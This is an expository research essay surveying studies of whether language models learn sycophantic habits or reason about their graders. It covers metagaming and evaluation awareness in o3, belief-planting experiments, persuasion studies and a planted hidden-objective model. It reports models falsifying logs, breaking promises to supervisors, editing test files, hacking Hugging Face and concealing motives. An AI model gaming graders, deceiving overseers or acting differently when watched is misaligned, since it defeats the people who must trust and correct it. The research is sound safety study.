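The shop's chatbot learned to tell customers that a television had an 8K screen when none did. It may have learned a habit of confirming whatever feature the customer asked about, or a more general procedure of working out what would earn a good rating and then supplying it. Both earn the same ratings in the shop, so we can't tell from the training results which one it learned. But they lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and only the general procedure is what Cotra calls playing the training game.

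### What each predicts

| Situation | A habit that pleases raters | Reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's preferences change | Continues until more training weakens it | Changes as soon as the model learns of the new preferences |
| A new exploit becomes possible | Helps only if the exploit resembles something training rewarded | May find the exploit on the first attempt |
| Nobody is grading | Continues | Gives no guidance, unless the model imagines a grader |

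A learned habit of flattery would not lead a model to invent citations for a grader that counts them without opening them. But a model that reasons about what the grader checks might invent them immediately, even if no such grader appeared in its training.

A model that flatters out of habit keeps flattering when nobody is grading. A model that reasons about its grader is harder to predict in that situation, because it has no approval to seek. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that such a model could behave badly when ungraded, even if its grader had been perfect throughout training.

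Real models may combine rater-pleasing habits with reasoning about the grader. A habit can also depend on the setting, so a model that flatters users in chat but not in coding tasks isn't necessarily thinking about who will rate it.

Bad behaviour also doesn't show whether a model is following a rater-pleasing habit or reasoning about the grader. In a well-known early case of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that this program had no concept of a grader. Meinke contrasts it with a model that sees it could write a test's expected outputs into its program, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly. That model is reward-seeking, although it does what its developers wanted.

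### How a slight preference for agreement grows

A model doesn't need any idea of a rater to become sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They start from the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty. It multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Their theorem is equivalent to

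odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × (m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers.

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, which gives agreeing answers about 0.4 points more reward. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, the share of agreeing answers changes as follows.

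| Weight of the penalty, β | Starting from 2% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. A 60–40 split can turn into almost constant agreement because training maximises the reward instead of reproducing the split. If a model never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has no such agreement to reinforce, so firm knowledge of the facts gives some protection.

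When the penalty β is large, the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections determine whether training makes agreement more or less common. A few unusually high-scoring answers can outweigh those averages when β is small. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 2. Corrections score higher on average, and training with β at 2 makes agreement slightly rarer. But training with β at 0.5 more than doubles the odds of agreement, because the agreeing answers that score 2 dominate m₁.

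Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections to raters' comparisons of the two. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than corrections. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers win 54 per cent of comparisons but have the lower average score. A few strongly preferred corrections can therefore outweigh a widespread but mild preference for agreement.

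The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so this optimisation made the model more honest on most questions. However, a model trained with reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than its counterpart trained without it.

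The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because a user with a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. They didn't test this, but it fits the stronger preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena's voters.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing, which subtracts β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward for agreeing answers wherever that number is positive. In the table's example, the correction is 0.4 points in every row. To use it, developers would have to know which of the users' beliefs were false and detect agreement reliably, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

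The mathematics has no term for what the model believes about its raters. If the raters' tastes changed tomorrow, a model that had become sycophantic in this way would agree just as often as before. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 may have had this kind of habit.

### Reasoning that models write down

Reasoning about the grader is easier to see in reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they act. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in its prompt.

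Researchers tracked o3 through a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 said it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tests. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but other kinds of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

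In one test, the model has to record values that exceed a required limit and might falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't simply due to longer reasoning.

In another test, incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. This reasoning increased considerably during training when the model learned that a score above a threshold would stop OpenAI from deploying it, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. A fixed habit of mentioning tests would probably have shown up in both versions.

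Safety training had uneven effects. On a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of samples between the end of this training and the released model. On the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down this part of its reasoning.

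How much these rates show is debatable. The definition depends on a boundary between the scenario and everything outside it, and a model can't see where the researchers drew that boundary. Many alignment tests look artificial, so a model that wonders what a test is for may just be reading its prompt accurately. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming is not harmful in itself. In one test, the model considered more kinds of oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The clearest cases are those in which the model speculates about hidden tests even though the task contains no mention of them.

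Metagaming was also rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations between OpenAI staff and Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### Signs of grader awareness inside the model

Models may also think about a grader without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in its Claude models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would probably check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, according to its system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* adds that the monitor detected this awareness even in episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned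 grading.

The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as quoted in a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that unspoken awareness of a grader was common in certain coding environments, especially those whose graders were easy to exploit. Anthropic detected it with a tool that translates internal activity into text and checked the findings with probes. Most of this awareness seemed to be a passive belief that the work would be graded, but in some cases the model appeared to be acting to satisfy the grader it presumed was there.

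Anthropic then suppressed these internal representations while the model worked. Some behaviours that graders encourage became less common, and the model earned less reward, so the representations were affecting what it did. But the changes were mostly superficial ones in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.

Another result in the same card fits the habit explanation better. When Anthropic made the training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding behaviours changed a lot, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly. The model may have learned to code in a certain style whenever a task looked like training, whether or not it was thinking about who would mark it. Anthropic also found that the representations were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

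In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered how training on its actions might shape future models. In some episodes it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its output to receive a negative reward. Turner's imaginary agent, which avoids the blueberry because eating it would change what it wants, seemed bizarre to one of his critics. These episodes make that combination of abilities less far-fetched, though the model wasn't necessarily protecting its own goals.

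### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Observing that a model represents a grader doesn't establish how it would act if it believed something else about the grader. The obvious experiment is to state a grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

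Prompts are unreliable for this purpose, though, because a capable model may recognise the test. When GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between a grader's preference and the users', it treated it as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. It might have done so out of concern for users or because it guessed that the testers wanted that style.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore planted the beliefs with synthetic document finetuning. One of their experiments concerns list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python, and explicit loops, which do the same in several lines. It has four steps:

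1. Generate documents about a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Generate a matching set in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
3. Finetune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't

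If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is +30 points, and the model leans towards the grader. A gap of −30 would mean it leaned towards users. The researchers average over several features using the difference in log-odds, so a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts the same as one from 95 to 98.

The researchers included a second party because a model can extend a belief about one party to others. In early trials with only one party, they used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes users share it. Making the two parties disagree rules out that explanation.

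The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, because a model might have imitated the models it read about. Each party's preference was described in about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The researchers tested three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. For each choice, they set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation against each other in all six possible pairs, with two versions of each contest. They therefore finetuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, which are versions of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training.

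### What happened over o3's training

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three pairs that included the grader. In the three pairs without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore made o3 more responsive to beliefs about its grader in particular, not just to any authority in its documents.

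Previously rewarded habits can't easily explain this. The researchers chose arbitrary preferences and planted them after the reinforcement learning, so no earlier reward could have taught the model to change its quotation marks when it learned something new about its grader. Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that none accounted for the trend.

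The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that models may have recalled the planted beliefs less often on the latter two. All four checkpoints came from a single training run.

The promise test involves a more serious choice than which quotation marks to use. The model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed the two. The table shows the share of attempts, out of about 300, in which the model broke its promise.

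| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest. The opposite belief made it keep its promise most of the time. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent rate would probably conclude that the model valued honesty.

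In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its work was usually graded on passing tests, made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in the log test, where beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one.

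These results bear on Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce reward optimisation spontaneously, but they don't refute it. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it. Turner's prediction covers only tampering with the reward or deceiving whoever assigns it. Switching to single quotation marks does neither. Breaking a promise to a supervisor comes closer, but in this test the supervisor didn't assign the reward.

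### Testing the measure on models with known preferences

To check that the measure didn't always point to the grader, the researchers tried it on models whose preferences they had set. They finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy clearly favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing copy had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

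On the other three coding tests, the measure identified the right party for the copies trained to please the grader and the leadership. The copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, although it had moved towards users compared with the original model. The researchers attribute this result to the training rather than the measure, because the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. Still, the exception makes a small gap between parties hard to interpret in a model whose preferences are unknown.

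A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, both of which had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Original | After training to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

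The measure agrees with Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly than Kimi did. The planted documents had nothing to do with editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would not be expected to change how it built lists, so these models had apparently learned something more general about satisfying a grader.

Meinke, who supervised the research, sees the same kind of generalisation in an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded this, so he attributes it to the pursuit of a high score. His explanation is plausible, but a general habit of getting past any obstacle to finish a task could also lead models to break in. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing what the models believed about their scoring and seeing whether they still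 broke in.

### A failed replication

During a course on AI safety, vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is a thoroughly documented open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. vigji published the code, the documents and every test output.

This is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes a model noticeably reward-seeking. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, and theories of which traits training selects predict that the amount and variety of training matter. The method could also have missed the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results. They warn that finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't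 suit it.

Reinforcement learning made Olmo more likely to remark that it was being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that the rate of such remarks was about 1 per cent after pretraining. It rose substantially when the model learned to imitate example answers, fell sharply when it trained on preferences between answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter model. If vigji's result is right, a model can become more aware of tests without becoming more inclined to do what it thinks a grader wants.

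### Graded tasks and everyday use

A more general objection is that models may behave differently in tasks that resemble their graded training than in everyday use. Some programmers complain that coding models keep overstating what they have achieved, even after the user objects. A model optimizing for that user's approval would stop, so the overstatement looks more like a habit that was rewarded in training and now serves no purpose. The same models can also be very good at software design, which is hard to check automatically, so more reinforcement learning has evidently not made them optimize only for passing tests.

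Defenders of the reward-seeking account can reply that models also cheat on tests fairly regularly in everyday coding. A model that ignores the user may be trying to please a grader it imagines. Besides tests, developers train models with AI graders that use detailed rubrics, which could have taught good design directly. If a model can't guess what a complicated rubric contains, its best strategy may be to do what the user wants.

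The two sides disagree less than it seems. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on both the model and the kind of situation it is in, and suggest that one model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. Anthropic's finding that awareness of the grader was weaker in deployment fits this view, as do the low rates of metagaming in ChatGPT and Codex. Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking is therefore stronger than these experiments support, at least for everyday conversation.

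### From automatic graders to human raters

The graders in these experiments were mostly automatic. In o3's capabilities training, they were largely programs that checked the model's work, and the planted documents described an automatic code grader. Nobody has yet run the two-copy experiment with beliefs about human raters, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether models reason about those raters' mistakes.

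There is some reason to think that models' reasoning about graders would carry over to human raters. In its written reasoning, o3 used words like "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably and referred vaguely to "watchers" and a "scoreboard", so its idea of a grader may be broad enough to include a person. Anthropic researchers had also planted beliefs in a model about the biases of reward models, which stand in for human raters, and the model acted on those beliefs.

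Chat gives a model fewer clues than coding does about how it will be graded. A coding task often comes with tests, and a model that reads them can predict fairly precisely what will pass. A rater's approval depends on tone, length and opinion as well as correctness, and raters differ. A model therefore gains less from predicting their preferences precisely, and simple habits such as agreeing and sounding sure already earn much of the reward. Olmo's remarks about being tested also became rarer during preference training, the stage most like learning from raters. However, this is only one model, and being aware of a test isn't the same as reasoning about a rater.

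Højmark and colleagues think their method could measure sycophancy, but they haven't tried it. One copy of a chat model could learn that paid raters reward confident answers while users want to hear about doubts, and the other copy could learn the reverse. If the difference between the copies grew during RLHF, the model would be learning to reason about raters. If the difference stayed near zero while the model became more sycophantic, habit would better explain the sycophancy. The method may not work for much longer. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expects that more capable models may recognize false documents.

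The answer affects what developers should do about rater error. If a model flatters out of habit, ratings that penalise flattery should gradually weaken the habit wherever it appears. If the model reasons about its raters, the same ratings may only teach it that these raters dislike flattery, and it could still flatter people who seem to enjoy it. The first question in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same research team, is whether reward-seeking models are harder to correct. The team thinks the argument that they are is strongest for models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

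## What models know about persuading people before feedback training begins

A model needs information about its raters' weaknesses to reason about them, and it may have learned a good deal before any rater judges its answers. Pretraining text includes psychology textbooks, advertising manuals, guides to rhetoric and many accounts of people who fell for scams or rumours. To predict this text, a model has to learn something about what people believe and what changes their minds.

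Knowledge of persuasion from before feedback training could matter because training may never reinforce an exploit that the policy almost never produces. Suppose a misleading answer wins approval only if it builds on a misconception that raters share, backs it with evidence they won't check and uses a tone they trust. A policy that does each of these independently in one of every 100 answers will do all three in only one in a million. A policy already trained on text containing the misconception and the usual arguments for it might do all three in one of every 100 answers, which is often enough for feedback training to reinforce the combination.

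For a model to exploit its raters' errors using what it already knows about persuasion, it must have that knowledge and be able to apply it, and feedback training must lead it to do so unprompted. There is good evidence that models have such knowledge and can apply it when asked. The evidence that training leads them to apply it unprompted is much weaker, and comes mostly from models that researchers prepared for such experiments.

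### Forecasting how people respond

The best-known early test is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 US survey experiments and had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the survey. Their forecast of each effect was the difference between the simulated groups. These forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

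The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results. On a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

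GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the size of the effects. This would make a model worse at exploiting its raters' errors. In the worked example earlier, a false answer scores higher than a true one only when raters get the question wrong more than half the time, so a model that overestimates how easily people are swayed would sometimes give a false answer when a true one would have scored higher.

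Models can also predict what people do outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. Predictions were less accurate for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested three known biases in foreign policy judgments, which are closer to a rater's systematic errors. People take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss, read hostile intent into a costly accident, and think less of a proposal when an adversary made it. GPT-4o simulations of people deciding alone reproduced the human result for all three biases. In simulations of group decisions, the effect had the same direction as in the human groups in five of six comparisons.

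These biases are famous, and GPT-4o's training data surely included descriptions of them, so the model may have memorised them rather than worked them out. A model can exploit a bias equally well either way, though memorisation would be a serious objection if the question were whether models understand people.

After pretraining, models still have much to learn about how people respond. In Kolluri, Wu and colleagues' *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, further training on 2.9 million responses from past experiments brought a 14-billion-parameter model's predictions 36 per cent closer to people's actual answers in studies it had not been trained on. Ratings are also records of how people respond, so feedback training could improve a model's knowledge of its raters while rewarding it for using that knowledge.

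### Predicting what people get wrong

To win approval, a model must be able to predict which false things people believe. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) examines one such belief. Worldwide, 69 per cent of people say they would give 1 per cent of their income to help address climate change, but people think only 43 per cent of others would. The researchers asked four models to estimate the perceived share for each of 125 countries.

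Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates were off by about 5 percentage points when it was given the country's true level of willingness, which was about as accurate as a regression fitted to the survey data. They were off by 7.6 points when it was given only the country's name. Its estimates of how far people underestimated each other's willingness had a correlation of 0.77 with the real gaps, compared with only 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so models of roughly the same generation differed greatly in this ability. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries with less internet access.

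Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether the models were reasoning or recalling. Swapping the names of countries hardly changed the errors, which counts against simple recall. But reversing the willingness figures didn't significantly change Claude's errors either, so it is unclear how Claude, the most accurate model, reached its answers.

Models are worse at predicting which particular questions people will get wrong, the quantity called q in the worked example. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazil's ENEM exam, the correlation between OpenAI o3's estimates and real difficulty ranged from 0.15 to 0.33, depending on the prompt. A model that can easily answer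 nearly every question may have trouble telling which ones people find hard.

Susceptibility to misinformation is hard to predict. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compares survey answers simulated by AI models with real ones, on false claims about health, climate and politics. The AI models gave too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to whom they know. Even statistical models given each person's attitudes, habits and social ties explained only 4 to 23 per cent of the variation in who believed or shared the claims. A policy in training usually has far less information about its rater, so it would have to rely on mistakes that most people make.

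There is less direct evidence about ratings. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) had people and models score the same 64 items for quality. On a 100-point scale, people scored items with a colour error about 20 points lower than items with an age error, while GPT-4o scored the two about equally. But GPT-4o was scoring the items itself, and it might have come closer to people's scores if the researchers had asked it to predict them.

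A theoretical result suggests that pretraining alone might produce something like a reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next token contains a reward function, which researchers can calculate from the model's token probabilities. The proof assumes that the training text consists of nearly perfect expert demonstrations. Web text does not meet this assumption, and a reward function recovered from a model trained on it would reflect what people tend to write, which may be quite different from what raters approve.

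Most of these tests used models that had already been through feedback training, so the results can't show how much of the models' knowledge about persuading people was there before that training began.

### Persuading people on request

Information about how people respond is of little use to a model that can't act on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Each listener rated a policy before and after talking with a model or a person who argued for it. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to persuade by providing information.

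The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. Their 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

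| Persuader | Change in listeners' opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

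In a separate test, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

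Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But raters usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it, so a model would still receive the full reward for an effect that fades over months.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

Those listeners had agreed to a debate, and the model's only instruction was to win it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters used it for everyday tasks over eight weeks. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up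 naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point change on its own is too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect on the full three-question scale was statistically significant. One reason for the difference is that openings were rare. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did hear the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark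 is probably also much weaker than a sustained case.

The voters also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers then generated replies to opening messages from these conversations under both sets of instructions. An open-source reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones.

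Training on approval might therefore discourage high-pressure arguments, even though they change more minds. This makes skill at political persuasion an imperfect guide to what a model could do to its raters. The model only has to convince a rater that its answer is good, which doesn't require changing a political opinion. Raters also read every answer they are given to judge, so the model always has a chance to persuade them.

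### How much comes from pretraining

None of the models in the debating study had been trained specifically to persuade. Their skill came from pretraining, general post-training and the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political persuasion, described earlier, help separate these sources.

The researchers trained open models of different sizes to imitate the same 100,000 example dialogues. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points of persuasion. The largest model used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of nearly 7 points from pretraining alone. By comparison, the reward model for persuasion added 2.32 points for open models, and prompting models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over just prompting them to be as persuasive as possible.

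An 8-billion-parameter Llama model moved opinions by about 6 points with only the conversational training and by about 9 with the persuasion reward model, so roughly two-thirds of its effect was there before anyone rewarded persuasion. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback training, because ChatGPT wrote the example dialogues and they may reflect some of its own feedback training.

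Among commercial models, which differ in their later training as well as in size, scale no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5, although GPT-4.5 was probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues expect future gains to come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. Their results are compatible with the view that pretraining supplied most of the ability that later training builds on.

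Little of this ability seems to involve insight into people. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.43 points. Prompts based on two techniques from persuasion research, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The models persuaded people mostly by quickly producing a lot of information about the subject, which any capable model can do even without insight into its audience.

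### Teaching a model its grader's biases

To test whether a model's knowledge affects what it exploits, researchers can add knowledge the model didn't have, though they can't remove everything it has read about people. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic added such knowledge in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), mainly to create a model with a secret goal that four teams of investigators could try to uncover. They trained the model on documents about biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that training had never rewarded.

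Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same synthetic documents, which describe 52 supposed biases. Reward models, according to these documents, like recipes that include chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places, the population of any country in brackets after its name, and answers that end by recommending a film. The procedure had four steps:

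1. Train the model on the documents, so that it learns what reward models supposedly like.
2. Sample several answers to each of many ordinary requests, using hidden instructions that make the model exploit the biases to different degrees.
3. Score each answer by how many biases it exploits, then train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest.
4. Leave five biases out of this training, removing every example in which one of them applied or appeared.

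The researchers then wrote 100 requests for each of ten biases: five that training had rewarded the model for exploiting and the five that it hadn't. Preference training made the model exploit both sets more often. Since no example had rewarded exploiting the second set, the model must have drawn on text from earlier training.

When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it generalised less well to the five remaining biases. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers, which is closer to ordinary feedback training, apparently did more to teach the model that its goal was to exploit biases.

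The model also showed some evidence of a shared mechanism. One feature of its internal activity turned on when the model added a country's population, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also when it read the documents about biases. The same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama, so it isn't specific to exploitation.

Another planted claim is that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in feedback training affect a model's behaviour. When a user remarked that its documentary recommendations felt tacked on, the model at first answered that reward models prefer such endings. After the researchers trained it further to resist questioning, it called the recommendations valuable suggestions. Anthropic's original model still revealed its motive in 11.4 per cent of samples when it had to continue a text about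 "the assistant" in the third person, but the replication's model almost never did.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can read about a grader's weakness and then exploit it without having been rewarded for that particular exploit. But the researchers made this easier by explaining each bias plainly in a large set of documents and using hidden instructions to get the first exploitative answers. In ordinary feedback training, the model would have to produce the first exploits without such instructions. The biases also belonged to reward models rather than people. Human misconceptions are scattered through pretraining text, and few passages connect them to how a model's answers will be scored.

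### Reading about models that cheat

Training on documents can also change a model's behaviour without any reward. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) wrote two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. In one set, Claude often cheats to maximise its reward, and in the other it never does. Both sets discuss cheating in general terms, without examples. The researchers trained several models on each set, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

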